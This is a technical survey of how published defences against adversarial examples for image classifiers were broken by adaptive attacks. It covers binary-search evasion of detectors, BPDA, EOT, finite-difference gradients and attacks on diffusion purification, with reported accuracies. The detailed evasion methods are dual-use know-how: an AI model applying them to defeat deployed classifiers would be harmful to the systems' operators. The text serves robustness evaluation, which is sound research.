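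### A binary search instead of a detector loss

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, subtitled "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", combined two tests that were supposed to conflict. Natural images usually keep their class under random noise, but a gradient attack can change their class in a few steps. The detector therefore rejects an input if either of these is true:

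- Gaussian noise changes the class probabilities by more than a threshold.
- An attack that the detector runs on the input needs too many gradient steps to change its class.

An adversarial example just across the decision boundary tends to fail the noise test. Pushing it further into the wrong class makes it robust to noise, but the detector's own attack then needs too many steps to move it out of that class.

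The number of steps is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Yu and colleagues approximated the step test with two loss terms, L₃ and L₄, and tested their defence by maximising

−(λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄).

L₁ is cross-entropy against the model's original probabilities, after swapping those of the right class and the target class. This favours a wrong answer with ordinary confidence. L₂ is the average change in the probabilities under noise. L₃ is low when one gradient step towards a random other class reaches it, and L₄ is low when one step away from the target class leaves it. The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, and the other terms were unweighted.

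On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1 and 20% false positives, the detector caught at least 49% of adversarial examples in all six attack settings. When the cross-entropy attack's step size increased from 0.01 to 0.1, the detection rate of the noise test alone fell from 58.5% to 6.6%, while the rate for the version of the step test that aims at a chosen class rose from 20.5% to 72.4%. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental trade-off for the attacker. The results support only the weaker conclusion that their search couldn't satisfy both tests at once, particularly since 80% of natural images do satisfy both.

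Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could handle all four terms together, and suspected that L₁ dominated the rest. The detector's PGD code also left out the sign of the gradient, which affected the defence as well as the attack. The detector uses the number of steps as a stand-in for distance to the decision boundary, but without the sign, a high count can mean the steps were tiny rather than the boundary far away. Yu and colleagues said the omission was intentional. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have worked better with the sign included.

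Feature matching was an option here too, but Tramèr and colleagues wanted to demonstrate a different kind of attack. They used a loss only to fool the classifier, and then searched for a point that passed both tests:

1. Run 100 steps of PGD, with the sign, to get a high-confidence adversarial example x_adv.
2. Draw a straight line from the clean image to it: x_α = αx_adv + (1 − α)x. Every point on the line is within the budget, because none is further from x than x_adv is.
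3. Test the point halfway along. If it passes the noise test but fails the step test, it is too far inside the wrong class, so continue with the half nearer the clean image. If it fails the noise test but passes the step test, it is too close to the boundary, so continue with the half nearer x_adv.
4. Stop when a misclassified point passes both tests. If a point fails both, generate a new x_adv and start again.

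(The printed updates for step 3 are the wrong way round, but the accompanying explanation gives the directions above.)

An earlier version tried 1,000 values of α for each image. This took several minutes because the detector runs its own attack for each value, and the search sometimes missed solutions that required α below 10^−4. Binary search tests only 20 values and narrows α to about one part in a million.

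The final attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with 0% detection on both, under the threat model Yu and colleagues used. Knowing which test each point had failed was enough for the attacker to replace L₂, L₃ and L₄.

### Where matching is likely to fail

If x′ matches the logits of x_t closely enough, the classifier predicts class t, so x′ is an adversarial example for the classifier alone. Close matching is therefore impossible on any image for which the classifier is robust, and adversarial training increases the number of such images. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to fail against *The Odds are Odd* if the detector is built on an adversarially trained network. They cite work by Engstrom and colleagues showing that it is hard to make such a network give an image the logits of an image from another class.

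But a failed match would not show that the detector works, because matching requires more than the attacker needs. Every value has to be close to that of one particular image. Suppose a detector accepts any wrong answer with a lead between 3 and 12, and the attacker tries to match an image with a lead of 8. If the budget allows a lead of only 4, the match fails, even though a wrong answer with a lead of 4 would pass the detector. Tramèr and colleagues suggest putting the confidence term s₂ directly into the loss in such cases.

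In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) attack each input and count the steps, as Yu and colleagues do, but they reject inputs that are too easy to attack rather than too hard. They reason that most attacks stop just across the decision boundary. This is true of the usual attacks but not of all adversarial examples, so they added a second detector for larger changes. When they also used adversarial training, the success rate of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 72% to 0%, though they designed those attacks themselves.

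### What a strong detector would imply

Even before anyone finds a successful attack, there is a way to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. Florian Tramèr, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector with a given robust accuracy at distance ε can be turned into a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The classifier never rejects anything. Given a possibly altered input x̂, it works as follows:

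1. Run the defended model, including its detector. If it accepts x̂, return its answer.
2. If it rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that it accepts, and return the answer for that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, take a clean image x on which the detector is robust at ε. The defended model accepts x and classifies it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies everything else within ε. Now let an attacker move x to x̂, a distance of at most ε/2. If the model accepts x̂, its answer is right. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. Whatever input x′ it finds satisfies

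distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so the model's answer for x′ is also right. The distance halves because the attacker and the search each use up half of ε. The same argument explains why an error-correcting code can correct about half as many errors as it can detect.

The search makes this classifier impractical. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine whole-number levels, so there are up to 9^3072 candidates, or about 10^2931. A gradient search would be faster but might miss the accepted inputs.

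Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction requires no extra training data, and evidence suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does. For example, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones. This evidence doesn't rule out a slow classifier that is far more robust than a fast one. But a very strong detector claim still implies a major advance in classification, which papers on detectors don't usually mention.

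To compare published claims, Tramèr computed a lower bound on the robust accuracy they imply:

100% − false positives − missed attacks − errors on clean images.

He then looked up the best known robust accuracy of an ordinary classifier at half the distance. The table shows five of the detectors.

| Detector | Dataset and ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
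| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞, 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier better than the best one known, mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

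A claim can pass this check and still be false. Roth and colleagues' claim was below the best known classifier's accuracy, but logit matching reduced their detector's detection rate to 0%. Yu and colleagues' claim was only two points above that accuracy because their detector wrongly rejects 20% of clean images and misses half the attacks.

The reduction also works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any input with a differently classified point within ε/2. This is slow too, and the detector may reject clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. (The proof needs a point halfway between two images, which always exists for L2 and L∞ but not for L0.)

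The best certified results come close to this factor of two. One classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33% and 32%.

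## What if the defence gives no useful gradient?

With feature matching, the attacker doesn't have to write down a detector's rule, but the search still needs gradients from the network. Some defences make these gradients zero, random or wrong, and PGD then fails even when adversarial examples exist well within the budget. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this effect gradient masking.

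Masking can be accidental, as it was with defensive distillation, which produced extreme logits. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in undefended networks trained on voting data. These networks often gave one class a probability of 1 and the other 0, again because of the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

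Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three kinds of masking:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect because some step of the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Rounding is the simplest example.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence makes random choices. The usual remedy is to average over those choices (EOT).
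- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations. If each of 100 consecutive steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it ends up about five billion times smaller. If each multiplies it by 1.2, it ends up about 80 million times larger.

Gradient masking is called "obfuscated gradients" when it follows necessarily from the defence's design. Masking can also arise when a network learns misleading gradients during training. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure its extent in a network.

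### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine proposed a way to characterise adversarial examples rather than a defence. The attacker knew each model's weights and the distribution of its random choices, but not the actual draws, and had to stay within the original paper's threat model.

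Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The table gives accuracy under attack for each defence that does not use adversarial training.

| Defence | Main kind of masking | Dataset | Original evaluation | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding an image from patches of clean ones | Shattered | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
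| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | Adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | Tested with a single gradient step | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | Strongest model: attack fooled it under 5% of the time | 55% |

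The other two defences, adversarial training and a variant of it, gave usable gradients, and the new attacks did not disprove the claims made for them.

One detector spots adversarial examples using local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours are distributed. The detector's designers added this measure to their attack loss, but the search failed because the neighbours change as the input moves. Athalye and colleagues left the detector out of the loss and made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

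Defense-GAN replaces each input x with the closest image that a generative network G can produce, which it finds by many steps of gradient descent. Computing a gradient through the whole search is what makes it vanish or explode. The attackers avoided this by searching over the generator's own input z:

maximise L(G(z), y) − λ‖G(z) − x‖².

The gradient then has to pass through G only once. If the defence always found the closest image, it would leave G(z) unchanged, and this attack would succeed every time. The real search was imperfect, and its errors helped the defence by moving the images enough to undo the attack. Even an attack on the actual search, using the method described next, succeeded only 45% of the time.

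### BPDA: the true function forwards, a smooth one backwards

A network computes its output layer by layer, and the gradient calculation goes back through the same layers, multiplying their slopes. One layer with a slope of zero is enough to make the whole gradient zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces the slope of that layer and leaves everything else alone:

1. Find the step g that has no useful gradient, and choose a smooth function s that behaves similarly.
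2. Run the complete defended model forwards on the current input, using the real g.
3. Compute the gradient backwards, using the slope of s in place of the slope of g.
4. Take a PGD step, and repeat from step 2.
5. Check the result on the real defended model.

The simplest substitute is the identity, s(x) = x, which has a slope of 1. The attacker then computes the classifier's gradient at g(x) and uses it as if it were the gradient at x.

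Suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the defence rounds it to one decimal place. Let the margin loss be 4u − 2.1, where u is the rounded value, so the model is wrong when the loss is positive. The original input is 0.43, the budget is 0.15 and the step size is 0.05.

| Input | After rounding | Real loss | Loss if rounding is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.38 |
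| 0.48 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.18 |
| 0.53 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

The real gradient is 4 × 0 = 0 in every row, so ordinary PGD never moves. BPDA uses 4 × 1 = 4, keeps stepping upwards and succeeds at 0.58. The step from 0.48 to 0.53 doesn't improve the real loss. Individual steps are often slightly wrong in this way, so BPDA tends to need more of them.

The last column shows why the forward pass should keep the real function. An attacker who removed the rounding and stopped at the first success would stop at 0.53, which the defended model still gets right. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective on thermometer encoding and didn't work at all on PixelDefend.

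Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because it turns each colour value into a list of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Entry k is 1 if x > k/10, and the attackers replaced this jump with a ramp,

s_k(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1),

which has a slope of 1 above the threshold. (The paper says that rounding the ramp down gives the original code, but it must mean rounding up.) On a network that also had adversarial training, the attack reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The designers had generated their training examples with a weaker attack, so the network had not learned to resist this one.

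### When the identity misleads

The identity is a fair substitute when g's output is close to its input and rises and falls with it over distances comparable to the budget. Fine rounding and JPEG compression both meet these conditions. The identity is a poor substitute when the defence changes the image in a way that changes the attacker's best direction.

Both a missing and an unnecessary substitute caused trouble in SABRE, a defence that processes images before an adversarially trained network classifies them. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, attacked four successive versions of its code:

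- In the original version, the processing was already differentiable, but the evaluation wrapped it in BPDA with the identity, which threw away a better gradient. Removing the wrapper took one line of code, and accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.
- The designers then added a rounding function meant to be differentiable. Its output rose with the input overall, but in jumps, and between the jumps it sloped slightly downwards. The computed gradient therefore pointed away from the adversarial examples. This time Carlini added the identity wrapper, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though on a model he had trained himself with the designers' code.
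- The next version rounded values to eight levels without any smoothing. The gradient was zero, and the defence appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. Carlini left out the rounding during the search and restored it for the final check, which gave 0%.
- The last version had no rounding, and PGD raised its accuracy to 100%. He reversed the direction of the steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. He does not establish why the gradients pointed backwards.

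Rounding can also give some real protection. On MNIST, the second version rounded every pixel to 0 or 1. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the pixel still rounds to 0. The attack succeeded only 21% of the time against this rounding, and 100% of the time when Carlini changed it to round to one decimal place.

Attacks on diffusion purification, which uses an image-generating model to clean the input, still commonly use the identity. According to *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), computing the exact gradient takes a lot of time and memory, so attackers typically ignore purification's effect on the gradient. If such an attack fails, the approximation may be the reason.

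### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy gradients on purpose. Most networks pass the values in each layer through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. They replaced it with k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), which keeps only the k largest values in the layer:

φ(v)_j = v_j if v_j is among the k largest values in v, and 0 otherwise.

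Suppose k = 2 and a layer computes the values 3, 2.01, 2.00 and −1. It outputs 3, 2.01, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the third value by 0.02, the output becomes 3, 0, 2.02 and 0. If the next layer subtracts the third value from the second, its result jumps from 2.01 to −2.02. With ReLU, the result would have moved from 0.01 to −0.01.

This can happen in every layer, and a jump in an early layer can rearrange all the later ones. Xiao and colleagues argue that the network can still learn because a weight update changes the pattern of winners for only a few images, and training adds up the loss over many. They knew of no smooth approximation that an attacker could use for BPDA, and expected any approximation's errors to build up from layer to layer.

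On CIFAR-10, with k set to a tenth of each layer's size and a budget of 0.031, they reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinarily trained network, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLU. With adversarial training, k-WTA kept 50.7% and ReLU 43.6%. (Tramèr and colleagues quote the k-WTA figure as 50.0%.)

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class along a random direction. The margin stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed roughly constant again, all while the input changed by no more than 0.1%. The attacker can change the input by up to about 3%, so the gradient on one of these flat stretches gives almost no information about the region the attacker can search.

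Their solution was to average over a wider area. At each step, they estimated the gradient from 20,000 random perturbations δ with a standard deviation σ of 8/255. One way to make such an estimate uses differences in the loss:

g(x) = average over δ of (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) · δ / (2σ²).

The rounding example illustrates why this works. The slope at 0.43 is zero, but the loss is 0.3 at 0.58 and −0.9 at 0.28. Dividing the difference of 1.2 by the distance of 0.3 gives a slope of 4, which is the slope BPDA gives using a substitute function.

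The paper is unclear about whether it used this estimate. Its text describes finite differences and a black-box attack, but its formula averages the network's own gradients at the random points. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) interprets the attack as averaging gradients and says that nobody had yet tried a query-based attack on k-WTA. The two methods agree when the loss is continuous, but only finite differences capture jumps in the loss. In the rounding example, averaging the gradients would still give zero.

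After 100 steps of the attack, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% on the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one. The attack used about two million evaluations per image.

The second result means that k-WTA removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. This is probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

### Logarithms that hide the gradient

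Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami didn't intend to mask gradients. Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, give each class a codeword, such as a list of 32 numbers that are each 1 or −1. Any two codewords differ in 16 places. Several separate networks each predict part of the list, and the defended model scores each class by how well its codeword matches the combined prediction:

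p_k is proportional to max(tanh(z) · C_k, 0).

Here C_k is the codeword for class k, z is the list of raw outputs, and tanh squeezes each output into the range from −1 to 1. An attacker has to change many parts of the prediction at once to change the answer. Verma and Swami reported 57.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for adversarial training.

The code took the logarithm of these probabilities, applied a softmax, and then took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy loss. In exact arithmetic the first logarithm does nothing, because the softmax exponentiates it again. On a computer it can ruin the gradient, because if the prediction matches one codeword perfectly, its match with every other codeword is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The squeezing function can also ruin the gradient, because tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic,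 which makes its computed slope zero.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the extra logarithm from the attack, and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss. Accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes five times from different random starts, and counted a success at any step of the search rather than only at the end. This brought accuracy below 5%.

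Verma and Swami considered gradient masking and rejected it because accuracy fell towards zero as the budget grew. But their MNIST model still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing a full list of such checks doesn't rule out masking.

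A more recent ensemble had a similar problem. "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, traced severe masking to the randomness and to the way the defence combines its parts. Standard adaptive techniques reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. (An earlier version of their report had a bug that made the perturbations ten times too large, so those results were invalid.)

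### Attacks that need no gradient

An attacker can also do without the model's gradients entirely.

Score-based attacks need the model's logits or probabilities for inputs the attacker chooses. They estimate the gradient from differences in the loss, as in the k-WTA formula. For a CIFAR-10 image, measuring the slope for each colour value separately takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for one gradient. Using random directions takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an undefended network whose logits are very finely rounded. Its computed gradients are zero or undefined, but loss differences over a slightly larger distance still give a useful estimate.

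Decision-based attacks need only the predicted class. A typical one starts from an input that the model puts in a different class from the original image, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original while keeping the predicted class wrong. The search only checks which side of the decision boundary each point is on, so it doesn't need smooth scores. It can take very many queries, but Tramèr and colleagues say it can do as well as a gradient attack if it runs until it stops improving.

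Transfer attacks need a substitute model, which the attacker can train on similar data or on artificial inputs labelled with the target's answers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's commercial classifier and 88.94% on Google's, using 800 queries to each. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* used transfer against models with masked gradients. The attack fooled a model made robust to changes of 0.15 up to 71.25% of the time, but was ineffective when the defence covered changes of 0.3.

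A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness because success depends on how similar the surrogate model is to the defended one. Two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations if they start training from different random weights. Transfer attacks also often need larger perturbations than direct attacks. Tramèr and colleagues give a rule of thumb that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. An attack that succeeds on at most half the images can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

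In the k-WTA paper, Xiao and colleagues made adversarial examples on another network and tested them on two adversarially trained models, one using ReLU and the other k-WTA. The ReLU model kept 71.0% accuracy and the k-WTA model 73.4%, so the two looked about equally robust. Under direct attack, accuracy fell to 43.6% for the ReLU model and 0.16% for the k-WTA model.

Transfer attacks work much better when the attacker builds the substitute by removing only the part of the defended model that masks the gradient. Carlini used this method to defeat the version of SABRE that rounded to eight levels.

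## What if the defence is random or cleans its input first?

A defence that makes random choices can defeat a gradient search even when the attacker computes every gradient correctly. The gradient for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next, and an altered image that fools the model once may fail when the attacker submits it again. Attacks on random defences therefore need a different search and a clear rule for counting successes.

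### Averaging at every step

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient for one draw with an average over many. Let r stand for the defence's random choices and L_r for the attack loss under those choices. Then

∇E_r[L_r(x′, y)] = E_r[∇L_r(x′, y)] ≈ (1/n)(∇L₁(x′, y) + … + ∇Lₙ(x′, y)),

where E_r is the average over all possible choices, and L₁ to Lₙ are the losses for n independent draws. The attacker makes n new draws at every step of PGD and steps along the averaged gradient.

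Restarting PGD n times takes about as much compute as averaging n draws at each step, but it doesn't make the gradient estimate at each step more accurate. Suppose raising one colour value raises the loss at an average rate of 0.2, and this rate varies between draws in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, while the average of 40 draws gives it 90%. An attacker who runs PGD 40 times with one draw per step still has only a 58% chance of moving the value the right way at each step. Small steps help a little because some of the errors cancel over a long run, but restarting doesn't average the gradient estimates across runs.

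### How many tries does the attacker get?

An altered image that fools a random defence on 10% of runs has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If the defender instead runs the model 21 times on each input and takes a majority vote, the same image fools the vote less than once in 500,000 submissions.

Average accuracy can't distinguish a defence that sometimes fails on every image from one that always fails on a few. Here are two imaginary defences with the same average:

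| Rule for counting | Every image fails on 10% of draws | A tenth of images always fail, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| One try per image | 90% | 90% |
| Attacker gets 20 tries | 12% | 90% |
| Defender votes over 21 draws | almost 100% | 90% |

The evaluator has to state in the threat model which row applies. One try is the right rule if the attacker can't retry, and the majority vote is right only if the operator will do 21 runs per input. The evaluator can get the figures for all three rows by testing each finished altered image on new random draws. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), a study of defences that clean images with a diffusion model, reports both the share of images that survive all of several tries and the share that survive a majority vote.

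Counting successes during the search is riskier. An attack that tests ten draws after each of 100 steps, and stops at the first mistake, has up to 1,000 chances to find one. Even if the model fails on only 0.5% of draws, the attack will "succeed" 99% of the time. The same procedure would succeed almost as often on an unaltered image with that failure rate.

### ME-Net

ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. It treats the image as a matrix and uses matrix estimation, which fills in missing entries by assuming that the matrix has a simple overall structure. The designers trained their classifier on images processed this way, and in one version they added adversarial training.

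The original evaluation was thorough by the standards of the time. Its main attack was PGD with BPDA, using the identity as the smooth substitute for the whole deletion and rebuilding step. Tramèr and colleagues repeated this attack with 200 steps on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, and measured accuracies of 35% for the standard model and 50% for the adversarially trained one, in line with the original paper.

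The evaluation of ME-Net used random restarts but did not average gradients over the random deletions. It also included score-based and decision-based attacks, both of which do badly against random defences. Two attacks designed for ME-Net did worse than PGD with BPDA, which suggests that they weren't well adapted to it.

Tramèr and colleagues kept the identity approximation and averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step. Accuracy fell to 15% for the standard model and 32% for the adversarially trained one. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. As with k-WTA, the attack used in training was probably too weak, because it didn't average over the deletions.

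They then looked for the cause of the remaining 15%. The identity was an obvious candidate, since it assumes that the rebuilt image is close to the original. On CIFAR-10 the two weren't close, because the rebuilding step hardly changed anything and its output looked much like the image with pixels missing. But the attack got slightly worse when they computed the true gradient through the deletions and used the identity only for the rebuilding.

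Tramèr and colleagues found the explanation when they attacked the classifier by itself, without the deletion and rebuilding steps. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although an ordinarily trained network usually falls to zero. Its gradients also formed recognisable shapes, as those of adversarially trained networks do. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network a little more robust, which supports part of the designers' reasoning. They concluded that attacks on the full defence were unlikely to push accuracy much below 15%, but left open whether a stronger attack could break the classifier itself.

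The defence can also use a slower rebuilding method, which takes about a second per image. The same attack reduced that version's accuracy to 13%. Nobody tested it with adversarial training, which would have taken around ten years of processor time.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), by Weili Nie and colleagues, used one to clean images before classification and called the method DiffPure. It works in two stages:

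1. Add random noise to the input: x_noisy = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · noise. A lower α means more noise.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise that is left, and the purifier removes part of it. Many versions also add a little fresh noise each time.

With α = 0.9 and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual in these models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 levels on the 0–255 scale. That is five times the attacker's 8 levels, so the noise hides the change to any single pixel, but it doesn't hide the pattern as a whole. A change of 8 levels in all 3,072 values has an L2 length of about 440 levels, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 40. So the denoising network has to discard the pattern for not looking like part of a natural photograph.

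Too much noise removes the object in the image along with the attack. Lee and Kim (2023) increased the number of noise steps from 30 to 300 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while accuracy under attack rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

Exact gradients are expensive because the attacker has to work back through every denoising step, and a program normally keeps all the network's internal values from each step in memory to do this. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes, and purifiers can take several hundred. Attackers have tried four ways round the problem:

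- **The identity.** BPDA with the identity works badly here because diffusion models change even unaltered images considerably, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found.
- **The adjoint method.** Nie and colleagues computed gradients by solving a related equation, which takes little memory. In theory the result is exact, but numerical errors can spoil it.
- **A surrogate process.** The attacker replaces many small denoising steps with a few large ones and computes the gradient through those.
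- **Checkpointing.** The program saves only the image between steps and recalculates the network's internal values on the way back. This gives exact gradients.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) measures how much memory and time checkpointing takes on another kind of purifier. Memory use stayed constant and running time doubled, while the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps.

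### From 71% to about 40%

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They attacked the full defence with AutoAttack and adjoint gradients, a more thorough test than in most earlier papers on purification.

When Lee and Kim ran PGD with EOT, accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The choice of attack mattered too, since AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left accuracy at 63.60%. Accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06% for GDMP, a related purifier that researchers had tested only by treating it as the identity in the backward pass.

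GDMP guides the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. This improves clean accuracy but also seems to preserve the attacker's perturbation. With one similarity measure, guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered accuracy under attack from 38.44% to 6.88%. Purification also lowered one adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, from 69.03% without purification to 58.24% with 100 noise steps.

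Kassis and colleagues used checkpointing and reported faults in every earlier implementation of it for these defences. Part of the problem was averaging over too few draws. Correcting the gradients reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% in an earlier evaluation to 48.05% under the same counting rule, even though the new attack took only 10 steps.

MimicDiffusion had a more basic fault. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so a useful gradient requires second derivatives, which the software switches off by default. The paper reported 92.67% accuracy. When the attack used working gradients, accuracy fell to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 purifications, and only 2.73% of images were classified correctly all 128 times.

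The table collects the DiffPure results. Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier than the others, so small differences between their rows and the rest mean little.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Rule for counting | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | One purification | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Identity | Vote of 10 | 72.27% |
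| Kassis and colleagues | Identity | Right on all 10 | 32.81% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Vote of 10 | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Right on all 10 | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | One purification | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average over 50 | 42.75% |

The rule for counting correct answers affects measured accuracy as much as the choice of gradients does. For the attack that used the identity, requiring all ten answers to be right lowered accuracy by 39 points, while switching to exact gradients lowered accuracy under the vote by 33 points.

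Du and colleagues think that some attack papers have overstated their success by recording the first random failure during the search. *DiffAttack* (2023), for instance, reported 46.88% accuracy for a purifier of this type. When Du and colleagues retested its adversarial examples after the search, accuracy was 55.49% with one new purification and 61.57% with 50.

Despite this disagreement, the two studies get similar results when they count in similar ways. DiffPure's accuracy is about 40% when the attacker gets one try and the defender combines many purifications. The margin of error is about 6 points in the study with 256 test images and about 4 points in the one with 510. If the attacker instead gets ten tries against single purifications, accuracy falls to 17%.

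Kassis and colleagues also prove that a gradient attack on the full defence steers the denoising process itself, so the attacker doesn't have to find a perturbation that survives a fixed cleaner. This removes one argument for expecting purification to work, that its output must always look like natural data. But the theorem doesn't establish how far an attacker can steer the process within a given budget, which only experiments can measure.

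Their strongest attack uses a different threat model. It limits changes to the image with LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity, instead of a norm. It also smooths the changes over neighbouring pixels, so random noise is less likely to drown them out. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. This counts against deploying the defence, but it puts no upper limit on robust accuracy at 8/255, because the altered images may be outside that budget.

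Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier that moves its input in 1,500 small noisy steps towards images that are likely under another kind of generative model. Accuracy fell from the originally reported 54.90% to 6.08%. They had to retrain the model with a smoother activation function to get usable gradients, but the retrained version still had 49.8% accuracy under the identity attack, so the retraining explains little of the drop. Mitch Hill, one of the three researchers, had helped design the defence.

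### How defenders have responded

Defenders have mostly accepted that the early figures were too high and built new purifiers. Lee and Kim proposed one themselves, which cleans the image eight times and adds less noise in the early rounds. It kept 55.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack, against 66.01% for an adversarially trained network of the same size. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it slightly beat adversarial training, 42.15% to 39.11%. That lead may not last, since the attack used surrogate gradients and only 20 steps. DiffPure scored 38.71% in the same test, and Du and colleagues later reduced that to 22% with exact gradients, on a sample of 100 images.

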